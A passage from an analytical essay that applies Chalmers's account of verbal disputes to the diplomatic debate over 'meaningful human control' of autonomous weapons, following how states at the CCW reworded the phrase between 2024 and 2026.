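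The same test applies to "control". Let control₁ mean that a person chooses the target shortly before the attack, and control₂ that people set the type of target, the area and the time in advance. Both sides can accept that the commander in Case B has control₂ but not control₁. If they also agree on which one a treaty should require, they were arguing only about a word. If one side demands control₁ and the other thinks control₂ is enough, they disagree about what the law should be.

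Chalmers points out that agreement can be verbal too, when people accept the same sentence only because they understand it differently. Crootof's States X, Y and Z, which could all vote for the same clause, are an example. Negotiators could therefore use the method before a dispute starts, by removing "control" from a draft and checking whether they still agree.

One limit of the method is that it doesn't separate ambiguity from vagueness. Chalmers discusses two people who agree on somebody's exact height but disagree about whether that person is tall. He counts their dispute as verbal in a broad sense, even if "tall" means the same thing to both. Two lawyers who agree on every fact about a six-hour search, and disagree only about whether it leaves "meaningful control", would likewise have nothing to argue about if they could no longer use the phrase. This is why the mediator should ask for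 the ranking first.

Banning words can also hide a moral disagreement. A Kantian and a consequentialist may agree on every fact about an act and still disagree about whether it is right. They can use "ought" if "right" is banned, but if every moral word is banned, they can't state their disagreement even though it remains. Chalmers calls such disputes "bedrock" because no more basic words are available to explain them. A mediator who bans "control" must therefore let the parties keep "ought", or a conflict of values could look like a misunderstanding.

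Finally, the wording itself sometimes matters. *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* (Cohnitz 2020) sets out the usual view that the right response to a merely verbal dispute is to declare it over. Chalmers accepts that nobody can do this when a law or a contract contains the word. Once a treaty requiring "control" is in force, a judge has to decide what the word covers. Until then, the drafters can choose different wording, so the method is more useful to them than to the judge.

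Words such as "torture" and "terrorism" also carry a judgement, and Chalmers notes that people's attitude to an act may depend on whether the community applies the word to it. A government whose weapons are said to lack "meaningful human control" sounds reckless, even to listeners who know exactly what the weapons do. So the government has a reason to argue over the term even if it knows exactly what its opponents mean by it.

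### Two hours or twelve

Suppose the army fits the munition in Case B with a larger fuel tank. A legal adviser thinks a commander may let it search for two hours at most, and an operations officer thinks twelve hours is acceptable. The area is still 300 square kilometres, and the munition still attacks only one type of radar.

Both of them accept a one-minute search, reject a thirty-day search, and think that control decreases as the search gets longer, so they share a scale. The larger tank raises no new kind of question. If neither can defend their own figure except by saying that it still feels like enough, the dispute comes from vagueness, and the army can end it by choosing a number.

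They may have more to say, though. When the mediator bans "control", both explain that they are worried about civilians who arrive after the commander's last look at the area. Both would accept a risk of up to 10 percent that this has happened near a radar by the end of the search. If such arrivals happen at random, with an average gap of m hours between them, the chance of at least one within t hours is

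1 − e^(−t/m)

The adviser believes the average gap is 20 hours, so a two-hour search carries a risk of 9.5 percent. The officer believes it is 120 hours, so a twelve-hour search carries the same risk. They have the same standard but disagree about a fact, which is not a kind of unclarity. A few weeks of drone footage could show whose estimate is closer.

Suppose the footage supports the adviser, so the risk in a twelve-hour search is 45 percent. The officer might give in, or might reply that a higher risk is justified because the radar guides missiles at aircraft and every hour of searching gives the crews a better chance of coming home. The two would then be weighing the lives of aircrew against those of civilians. A two-hour limit would still settle what the commander may do, but it would do so by overruling the officer.

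### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The United States uses its own phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also known as Directive 3000.09, requires engineers to design weapons so that the people in charge of them can apply such judgment. The phrase dates from the 2012 version. According to CNAS (2023), an American think tank, it has been a central part of the American position at the United Nations, and the 2023 revision left it unchanged. Human Rights Watch (2023), a campaigning organisation, called the revision a missed opportunity to clear up the ambiguities of the old text.

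The American case against "meaningful human control" began as a complaint about clarity. Michael Meier (2016), in *U.S. Supports Continued Substantive Discussion of LAWS in the CCW*, told the Geneva meeting that many delegations, including his own, were concerned that the term was subjective and hard to understand. This concern is a weak reason to prefer "appropriate", which has at least as many borderline cases as "meaningful". The United States' working paper *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018) calls "appropriate" a flexible term. The right level of human involvement can differ between weapons, and even between functions of the same weapon. Less human involvement may be more appropriate in a system that shoots down missiles, because the machine is faster and more accurate than a gunner.

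The paper's better argument is that judgment and control are different. In the American view, an operator who approves every strike by reflex has control without judgment, and the reverse can also happen. A US Air Force system takes over an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and returns control to the pilot once the danger has passed. The pilot loses control for a few seconds, but the aircraft stays in the air, as the pilot wants.

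If this is right, the two phrases don't describe degrees of the same thing, because more control need not bring more judgment. Missile defences and missiles that home in on radar were in service long before either phrase came into use, so the dispute also didn't start with an unforeseen weapon. The United States worries about open texture when it argues that new technology could soon make any fixed standard obsolete, but that is an objection to writing detailed rules and applies to both phrases.

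When the mediator bans "control" and "judgment", along with "meaningful" and "appropriate", Roff and Moyes stop disagreeing with the United States about the operator who approves strikes by reflex. This part of the dispute is verbal, because both sides find such conduct inadequate and differ only over whether to call it control.

Roff goes much further. In a 2024 post for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, Roff recalls a December 2016 paper, written with support from Canada's defence department, which argued that the two phrases are "essentially saying the same thing". The paper argued first that the Pentagon's law of war manual places the duties of distinction and proportionality on people, since a weapon can't have duties, and that supporters of meaningful human control agree. It also argued that American doctrine already contains what those supporters want under other names. "Positive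 control" is the assurance that forces will carry out authorised instructions, and "negative control" is the prevention of unauthorised use.

On this view, control consists of the processes and rules people use to manage the conduct of war. Nobody has ever had complete physical control over a weapon, since even a stone is out of the thrower's control once it leaves the sling. Roff therefore rejects the idea that a person must press a button for every shot. The American working paper's argument that "manual control" is unnecessary seems meant to prevent the same requirement.

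Other evidence supports Roff. The ICRC blog post *Autonomous control is human control* explains meaningful human control as whatever measures, human or technical, ensure that an operation follows the commander's intent and the law. That is very close to the American account of appropriate judgment. The United States also uses "control" approvingly when it means control over force rather than over the machine. Its 2018 paper states that smart weapons have increased states' control over the use of force. A later US submission to the UN Secretary-General explains that the United States does not use "meaningful human control" in its policies. Yet the same document quotes, with approval, the experts' 2023 finding that control over weapons is needed to comply with humanitarian law, and adds that software can provide that control.

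Much of the quarrel disappears when the words are removed, but one question that remains is whether a commander may send the munition on a twelve-hour search if the commander intends it to last that long and the munition reliably stops on time. The directive requires weapons to complete their attacks within a time and area "consistent with commander and operator intentions", and otherwise to stop or ask for further instructions, but it sets no maximum. A twelve-hour search would satisfy that clause, though the munition would need approval from three senior officials before development and again before the army could field it, and the commander would still have to obey the law of war. Anyone who wants a limit on the commander as well as the machine will find this inadequate.

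Roff's conclusions point to the same gap. Article 36's *Artificial intelligence in weapons systems and meaningful human control* summarises the 2016 paper as finding that deployment needs "serious limitations" if commanders are to keep making the judgments the law requires of them. But the American working paper describes the directive as a deliberate decision to permit weapons whose programs make targeting "decisions". Two parties can agree that the law puts duties on people and still disagree about how much of the work those people may hand over. Roff concedes this in the 2024 post, which calls the limits of permissible delegation "the rub" and says the debate has merely disguised them as other problems.

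Both sides appeal to values. The United States argues that control is useful for protecting civilians but should not be "an end in itself", and that using a technology that protects them better is probably more ethical than refusing it. Human Rights Watch (2018) called it a moral imperative that human qualities should inform the use of force, because machines have no compassion. Someone who holds the US view could welcome a very reliable weapon that nobody supervises, but someone who holds the Human Rights Watch view could not. The dispute is partly verbal, and the rest is a contested question of value.

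Human Rights Watch's statements show that little of the dispute over "meaningful human control" depends on the name. In 2018 it called the phrase the strongest formulation. In January 2026 it asked for a ban on systems that inherently lack either meaningful human control or "context-appropriate human judgment and control", and added that "the characterization is more important than the specific term", by which it seems to have meant the description of what people must be able to do. It also asked to restore a deleted requirement that a weapon's effects be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Human Rights Watch was willing to give up its preferred phrase but still wanted the ban, so the change of wording would offer nothing to a government that opposes new prohibitions.

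### The three complaints

Crootof complained that States X, Y and Z endorse the same principle but take on different duties. These duties seem to run from approving each shot, through a veto, to programming alone, but they don't form a single scale, because Cases B and C showed that directing attacks and limiting their effects can't be placed on one. If the mediator bans "control", the three states can agree about who does what in each case, so the complaint is mainly about ambiguity. Crootof's example doesn't include the states' reasons, so we can't know whether they would also disagree about what the law ought to require.

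Ekelhof's pilot, who bombs an unseen compound relying on other people's work, presents a different problem. Everyone can agree that the pilot pressed the switch and that the staff studied the target, but "meaningful human control" doesn't specify who must have control. This is vagueness in the everyday sense, a lack of detail. The four questions reveal it only indirectly, when one person meant the pilot's control and another meant the air force's. Adding a few words would fix it. Zamani's post for the Lieber Institute proposes one way to do this, which is to treat the requirement as a framework for the institutions that review and regulate weapons, not as a test for the battlefield. People who believe that somebody must decide at the moment of attack would reject that choice because of their values.

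Holland Michel objected to the word "meaningful", but he also described two ideas of control, a hand on the trigger and control shared with an engineer. When each side has to state its view without the word "control", the two ideas turn out to be different. This is another case of ambiguity, unless both sides would rank the engineer and the operator on one scale. His worry about a kill-switch that nobody ever touches can still be stated without the word, and it concerns what users should have to do. Of these examples, only the tired operator, who may or may not be attentive enough to count as "mindful", is a borderline case.

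### Asking officers, lawyers and the public

All these verdicts rest on what a few people have written. A survey could show how more people apply the term, but no published study seems to have asked officers, lawyers or the public whether particular weapons are under meaningful human control. Researchers have measured related attitudes. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. It used a conjoint experiment, in which participants judge descriptions that differ in several features at once, to find out what shapes the officers' trust in AI for strategic decisions.

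The Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* reports an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target affected people's support similarly in all four countries. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference.

Neither trust in a weapon nor support for it can substitute for a judgement about control. A person may trust a weapon because it needs no supervision, or oppose one that a human operates throughout.

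To study the term itself, researchers would have to ask about several versions of the same weapon. Suppose 100 lawyers read about the munition in Case B and say whether the commander has meaningful control. The table shows two invented sets of results.

| Length of search | "Yes", first set | "Yes", second set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98 | 52 |
| 2 hours | 80 | 51 |
| 6 hours | 50 | 50 |
| 12 hours | 20 | 49 |

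In both sets, the lawyers split evenly over the six-hour search, so asking only about that search would not distinguish the sets. In the first set, nearly everyone accepts the shortest search and support falls as the search gets longer, which suggests that the lawyers share a scale with borderline cases in the middle. In the second set, about half accept searches of any length and about half reject them all, probably because they mean different things by "control".

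Asking the same people again a month later would help confirm this. Someone who hesitates over a borderline case may well change their answer, but someone who uses the term in a different sense should give the same one.

The study should then replace the phrase with plain questions, such as whether a person chose the individual target. If the lawyers in the second set then agree, their disagreement was verbal. To test for open texture, the study could add a swarm and check whether people who agreed about single munitions disagree about the swarm. It should also ask separately whether the law ought to allow each weapon. If people think a weapon is uncontrolled only because they dislike it, their answers about control should change when the same weapon is described as an enemy's instead of their own army's.

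The choice of participants also matters. Officers know what a commander can normally find out before a launch, and lawyers know how courts read similar words, while the public may have to rely on the description alone. The answers of delegates in Geneva would matter most, but they are probably the least likely to fill in a questionnaire, and agreement within one country or profession would not show that they agree.

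### Mixed disputes and hidden reasons

For many disputes, the answer to more than one question is "yes." Suppose two delegates disagree about the analyst in Case C. One thinks five seconds per nomination is enough, because the analyst only needs to be able to stop a strike. The other wants two minutes, because the analyst needs to understand the strike. They disagree about the purpose of the time as well as the amount, so a compromise of one minute would satisfy neither of them for long. They should settle what the time is for before they choose a number, and in doing so they may find that they value different things.

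The procedure also relies on honest answers. A government that fears restrictions on its own weapons may complain about vagueness instead because that sounds more reasonable. One way to check is to offer it an exact definition. If it accepts, its complaint was probably sincere. If it rejects every definition offered, vagueness was not its main objection.

The American working paper shows why this check needs care. In it, the United States complains that "human control" has divergent interpretations, but also opposes new standards that would make the requirement exact. These positions are consistent if the United States believes, as it has often stated, that existing humanitarian law is enough. It would then think that the phrase is unclear and that clarifying it is a waste of time, so its opposition to new standards doesn't by itself show that its complaint is a pretext.

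Appeals to values can hide interests too. A government may invoke human dignity when it wants to ban a weapon that only its rivals can build. The mediator can't know the delegates' motives, but can ask whether they would apply the same reason to a weapon their own army is about to buy.

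## What states' drafting from 2024 to 2026 shows

From 2024 to 2026, delegates in Geneva tried to state the requirement for "meaningful human control" more precisely, as critics of the term had asked. Clearer wording could end some of their disputes, but others continued even though everyone understood the wording.

### Three versions of one phrase

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the experts' group, introduced a draft in 2024 and kept revising it. Delegates called it the rolling text. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025) lists new versions of all or part of it for November 2024 and March, May and September 2025.

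Most participants had already stopped using "meaningful", and the draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". According to SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms and conflict, this phrase was one of two subjects that got particular attention in 2025. "Context-appropriate" has borderline cases too, but the draft also listed measures for putting the phrase into practice.

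The phrase changed twice more in the summer of 2026. The chair said in the opening session that he had circulated a draft final report on 7 July and "additional suggestions" on 11 August, after informal consultations (United Nations, 2026).

| Date | Draft | Main phrase |
|---|---|---|
| 18 December 2025 | Rolling text | "context-appropriate human judgement and control" |
| 7 July 2026 | Draft final report | "human judgement and control" |
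| August 2026 | Chair's additional suggestions | "control and human judgement" |
| 4 September 2026 | Adopted report | "control and human judgement" |

The measures also moved from paragraph 36 of the July draft to paragraph 38 of the chair's suggestions. By the last day, at least one of them was back in paragraph 36.

Campaigners noticed that the word "meaningful" had gone. The programme of side events published by UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, includes a discussion of "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'". Belgium's delegate reminded the meeting that even "human judgement and control" was a compromise for governments that had first asked for meaningful human control.

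This history fits poorly with Holland Michel's view that the word "meaningful" caused much of the deadlock. The main phrase no longer contained the word when he wrote in April 2026, and the delegates argued about the remaining words instead. In his favour, the group did reach consensus once the phrase contained neither "meaningful" nor "context-appropriate". But the group had changed much else by then, so removing the adjectives may not explain the consensus.

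### Which noun "human" describes

If a menu lists "hot soup and bread", "hot" can describe the soup alone or both items. "Bread and hot soup" has only one reading, in which "hot" describes the soup and the bread could be hot or cold.

"Human judgement and control" is ambiguous in the same way, although most people would take "human" to describe both nouns. In the new phrase, "control and human judgement", it describes only the judgement, which leaves open whether a machine may exercise the control. The difference comes from the position of "human", not the order of the nouns. SIPRI's yearbook puts control first, giving the 2025 phrase as "human control and judgment", but readers would still take "human" to cover judgment.

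Pakistan's delegate objected to the reversal on these grounds. In the United Nations (2026) transcript of an afternoon early in the final session, the delegate argues that people take measures of control just as they make judgments. People set the area, the duration and the type of target, and people keep the ability to switch the weapon off. If the text says "human" only of judgment, a reader might conclude that a machine could control itself. (The United Nations makes these transcripts by speech recognition and doesn't treat them as official records. They render LAWS, the abbreviation for lethal autonomous weapon systems, as "laws" and sometimes "loss", so they are a better guide to a delegation's position than to its exact words.)

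Repeating "human" would remove the ambiguity, since "human control and human judgement" can be read only one way. It would also have met Pakistan's objection, but the governments that supported the reversal had other reasons for it.

The United Kingdom thought the new order better described how states control their armed forces. It held that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls that may be necessary, and that the judgment the law requires must stay human. Suppose that software turns the munition in Case B back at the edge of its search area. No person acts at that moment, but the software applies a limit that a person set. Pakistan would probably call this human control because a person set the limit, while the United Kingdom might call it a technical control that gives effect to human judgment. If they agree on what happened and on whether it was enough, this part of their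 dispute is verbal.

Israel gave a different reason, saying that when the two nouns form a single concept, some readers will think the text requires ongoing human control over the weapon's operation. In its view, people can also exercise judgment through the system's design, its operating limits, the mission plan and the decision to activate the system. Norway pointed out that the July draft already made clear that it did not necessarily mean constant direct control. Israel still wanted the reversal, and also wanted to delete a clause requiring people to determine that an attack would be lawful. Its disagreement with Pakistan is therefore about what people have to do, and repeating "human" would only have made the text less acceptable to Israel.

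Norway disliked the reversal because machines are taking over more and more tasks from people. It wanted the phrase to convey that people stay central to the use of force, that they apply the law to the facts, and that they can impose the result on the weapon. But it was willing to accept the new order if the rest of the text kept these points. Greece could accept it because the chair stated in the next sentence that human beings exercise the control. Bulgaria accepted it only together with that sentence.

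The group adopted "control and human judgement". The chair presented the report to a preparatory meeting a week later and said that it required both control and judgement to ensure compliance with international law applicable in armed conflict, and specified how people exercise them, according to another United Nations transcript.

Readers have since described the result in opposite ways. Human Rights Watch, in *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), welcomes the text for affirming that "human control and judgment" are required, which puts "human" back in front of both nouns. The Korean news weekly 한겨레21 reports in *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026) that wording on human control has been left out. The weekly may also have had other deletions in mind, but its summary would have been harder to defend if the text had included "human" before both nouns.

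### When a decision before launch is enough

Pakistan's other objection was to three words in the chair's next sentence, which stated that human beings exercise control directly or indirectly, "provided they determine" from the attack's anticipated effects that it will comply with humanitarian law. The delegate called the issue "perhaps a question of grammar" but thought the consequences were large.

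Suppose parents write in a note that the babysitter looks after the children directly or indirectly, provided she determines at seven o'clock that they will be safe. The parents mean for her to look after the children and also think ahead. But a babysitter who checks on the children at seven and then goes to the cinema could claim to have followed the note.

The commander in Case B could make the same claim. Before the launch, the commander determines in good faith that the attack will be lawful, and afterwards nobody can affect the munition. Pakistan feared that such a determination would substitute for control. It distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from the capacity to act, which nobody has after this launch, however careful the commander was.

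Israel objected to the same clause because it might require a person to make a determination for each use of a weapon, which Israel said humanitarian law does not demand. This objection is compatible with Pakistan's, which was based on the fear that a determination would be sufficient.

A drafter could address Pakistan's fear by requiring people both to exercise control and to determine that the attack is lawful. That would not work for Israel, which proposed that people exercise control directly or indirectly "provided that the use of laws will comply with applicable IHL". Under Israel's wording, almost any lawful attack would count as controlled, and the paragraph would forbid nothing that existing law permits, which is the outcome Belgium and Ireland wanted to avoid.

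Norway shared Pakistan's concern. It thought the clause implied that a determination before activation is always enough, when it is only sometimes enough. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires constant care to spare civilians, and Norway argued that this means making the determination again when circumstances change.

### Throughout the operation

Ireland had proposed that people must "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment" and do so "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore replied that this seemed to demand constant human control, which contradicts the idea of autonomy. It gave the example of air defence, where a person is unlikely to have the time or mental capacity to intervene meaningfully if incoming threats arrive within seconds.

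The officer in Case A is in this position. Finland added that every weapon has a point of no return, after which nobody can call off the attack. It suggested that an autonomous weapon might be able to use its own sensors to abort later than a person could.

Norway answered that Ireland's clause did not require constant direct control. It read the clause to mean that whenever the law requires a judgment, people must be able to apply the result to the weapon at that point. So "throughout" could mean either at every moment or whenever the law requires a judgment. On Norway's reading, the officer in Case A could comply by deciding when to switch the system on and off.

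Better wording can end this dispute about Case A. Finland proposed deleting "throughout the operation of the system", and Norway proposed adding that people must be able to act "where reassessment is required by changing circumstances". Either change would let the officer use the missile defence.

The two changes have different effects on Case B. If a bus stops beside the radar an hour after launch, Norway's addition would require some way to respond, and the commander has none. With Finland's deletion, the commander could argue that the judgment made at launch had already taken effect through the limits on area and time. Even when the wording is clear enough to show this, delegates still have to decide whether to allow the munition.

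### Whose judgment

Some gaps were much easier to fill. Under one measure the chair suggested, a weapon's mission parameters could not change substantially unless a human made or authorised the change. Belgium noticed that this could be any human. For example, the weapon might propose a new target area, and an employee of its manufacturer might approve it. Belgium suggested adding the words "a human operating the system".

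The Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security, speaking also for Utrecht University, proposed naming the people who must exercise judgment as "those who plan or decide upon an attack", a phrase that humanitarian law already uses. This would partly answer Ekelhof's question about the pilot who bombs an unseen compound. The commander and staff who planned the attack would have to exercise judgment. The pilot would have to do so only if involved in deciding on the attack, and people could still disagree about whether releasing the bomb is a decision.

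### A list without numbers

The chair suggested four measures. First, there would be a responsible chain of command, with a human assessment of the legal obligations. Second, the people responsible for the weapon would have to be able to limit its effects, for instance by restricting the types of target, the duration and the area. Third, the mission parameters could not change substantially without human authority. Fourth, people would have to be able to deactivate the weapon in a timely manner.

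The ICRC's delegate observed that the measures "don't prescribe specific thresholds". They set no maximum area or duration for a search. They don't settle the argument between the legal adviser who would allow two hours and the operations officer who would allow twelve, since both searches have a limited duration.

The delegates argued more about which scales to list than about what values to set on them. An earlier version had mentioned the number of engagements, meaning how many attacks a weapon may carry out by itself, and the ICRC, Norway and Nigeria wanted to restore it. Norway thought that limiting the number of attacks before someone had to authorise more was a very practical way to keep the results in line with the commander's intent. Denmark welcomed the deletion. China would have kept only the types of targets, because it found the references to scale, duration and area too limiting.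 Even the longest of these lists gave the scales no weights, so it would not have shown how to compare Weapon P with Weapon Q.

The few arguments about thresholds concerned single words. The United States objected to "timely" because humanitarian law sets no general time limits on the operation of weapons. It preferred to require that people neutralise a weapon, as far as feasible, once the weapon no longer serves its military purpose. China called "responsible" a subjective judgment. Canada considered adding "reasonably" before "anticipated", which would make a standard more lenient without making it more precise.

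The word "can" caused a different problem. The ICRC pointed out that two of the measures required only that users can limit the effects or deactivate the weapon, not that they do so. A kill-switch that nobody touches would satisfy such a measure, as Holland Michel had complained. The United States, the government best known for opposing "meaningful human control", also thought "can" too weak in the measure on effects. It asked for the measure to say that people need to limit the effects "as necessary under these rules", which would tie the duty to existing law.

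### Mandatory, optional or neither

The longest dispute over the measures was about whether every state must follow all of them. The ICRC said that all were required, though the details would vary. It argued that the measures were already so general that making them optional would leave them meaningless. Belgium, Panama and Bangladesh also wanted them to be obligatory. Israel proposed that the measures "can include, where appropriate" those on the list. Australia could not support wording that required them in all circumstances, and Canada did not regard them as existing or cumulative obligations.

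The United States took a middle position. In its view, the rules on attacks always require a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the expected effects, and measures that limit harm to civilians. They would require intervening in a weapon's operation or neutralising the weapon only when that is feasible.

This dispute is about what the law should require. The delegates all understood the word "mandatory", and if the mediator banned it, they would still disagree about whether an army that skips a measure has broken a rule.

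The chair's introductory words left open whether the measures were mandatory or optional. Norway called the wording "quite clever" for describing them as neither, and thought it could bridge the differences. Pakistan wanted an obligation, but said that if the group couldn't agree on one, it should not make the measures optional either. Diplomats call this kind of wording constructive ambiguity, and the delegates discussed it openly. Ukraine's delegate noted that "control" and "judgment" were still not entirely defined. The delegate accepted that negotiators may leave a term undefined on purpose, but wanted the group to do so "with our eyes open".

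Panama's delegate rejected the whole complaint, saying human control was "not new or vague" because it resulted from more than ten years of discussion. Panama is right that the delegates understood one another's positions far better than they had in 2014. But knowing that Israel and Norway want different things does not make a phrase they both accept more exact. The same afternoon, Sri Lanka, which also wanted strong human control, called the distinction between direct and indirect control "dangerously vague".

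### What nearly everyone accepted

The drafting did settle that the text should not require constant direct control. Nearly all the delegations that spoke on this point agreed, including Denmark, Israel, Norway, Pakistan, China, Belgium and Bulgaria, though the last five preferred "human" to cover both nouns. The ICRC explained that humanitarian law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly.

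This goes against Crootof's State X, which wants a person to approve every action. A government can still forbid its own forces to use the missile defence in Case A, but it can hardly claim that most other governments understand the phrase as State X does. Sri Lanka was the clearest exception. It argued that letting algorithms operate without continuous oversight undermines the law, but it accepted that armed forces may have practical reasons for indirect control and welcomed attempts at compromise.

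Turkey's statement on the last day shows what the delegates had clarified and what they had left open. According to the United Nations transcript, Turkey recorded its understanding that "control and human judgement" does not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. Norway could have said the same. Turkey also recorded that the measure on mission parameters does not prevent a weapon from acting autonomously within limits a person has authorised in advance.

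Turkey claimed that the phrase adds nothing to existing law, and the ICRC also denied that it was asking for a new rule. But the ICRC believes that existing law already requires people to anticipate, direct and limit a weapon's effects, and it regarded every measure on the list as necessary. Israel and Australia also relied on existing law but concluded that the measures are tools an army may or may not need. These governments and the ICRC can all accept the sentence "this creates no new standard" because they disagree about what existing law requires, which Chalmers would call a verbal agreement.

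### Were they arguing about meaning at all?

A sceptic could say that the delegates understood the words well enough and were bargaining over obligations. One sign of this is that they traded changes in wording. Belgium, for example, was prepared to accept a version with the reversal in return for a stronger paragraph 36 and a mandatory list. Concessions can't settle a disagreement about what a word means, but people can trade them over what a rule will require. The December draft encouraged such trades, since GGE on LAWS recorded that no part of the text had consensus until all of it did.

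Turkey's statement supports the sceptic more strongly. Turkey accepted several sentences containing "must" on the understanding that they reflected only the obligations each state already had. It added that the group's work should not become a step towards a legally binding instrument. The statement contains no request for clearer wording.

The number of governments willing to negotiate also grew while the phrase was still in dispute. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025) reports that 42 states said in September 2025 that they were ready to move towards negotiations based on the draft. By the end of the March 2026 session there were more than 70, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation. These governments evidently thought the draft was clear enough to start negotiating from.

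The removal of the words "predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" also fits this explanation. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) asked for the words to be restored and called these characteristics essential to meaningful control. According to a United Nations transcript, one delegation complained in the final session that some of the terms have separate technical meanings. The delegation thought a weapon should be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgment.

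That delegation had found a real ambiguity and had a reasonable remedy for it. But the group removed the references to all four. By the chair's account, the report now requires that people be able to understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. The new wording is easier to read and seems to demand less. Human Rights Watch says certain states, including Russia and the United States, weakened the text, which also lost its references to ethical considerations and to the weapons' design and development. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute.

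But bargaining can't explain everything. "Throughout" did have two readings, and Singapore's point about air defence would be correct whatever weapons Singapore owned. Israel's worry about how people might read "human judgement and control" also had a basis, because Sri Lanka argued for something close to the continuous oversight that Israel feared. Denmark said it could be flexible about the term as long as the text properly reflected the need for human involvement, as one would expect if it cared more about the rule than the label.

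The two explanations also support each other. A government that fears an obligation has a reason to search a draft for wording that could be read as creating one, and it will sometimes find a real ambiguity. Fixing the wording then shows whether the government has a further objection. Norway's explanation of "throughout" could in principle have satisfied Singapore, but Israel would still have objected to the requirement that a person determine anything.

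Some demands were separate from the question of how to define control. ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a blog post of 3 December, calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Such a ban would apply however much control a commander had over the weapon, so no definition of control could establish it.

### "Elaborate", "negotiate" and "instrument"

The experts' group recommended that the CCW's review conference endorse the group's text and decide by consensus how the work should continue. Austria told the preparatory meeting that another mandate limited to deliberation would not resolve the outstanding issues, and that states needed to avoid "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations". Russia wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion.

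States reached agreement on 21 November 2026. AFP reported that they had opened a path towards an international agreement on regulating autonomous weapons (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, The New Indian Express, 2026). Most states favoured a binding agreement, but countries that have the technology, including the United States and Russia, were reluctant. Stanciuc reported that the talks had ended without a mandate for a treaty and would continue until 2028 (*'You cannot hold a machine accountable'*, 2026).

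In the last dispute, Russia would accept "elaborate" but not "negotiate". Every delegate knew that "negotiate" would have committed the group to more, so the dispute was hardly about vagueness. States agreed to elaborate an "instrument", a general word that covers both a binding protocol and a political declaration, and they have not yet decided which they are drafting.
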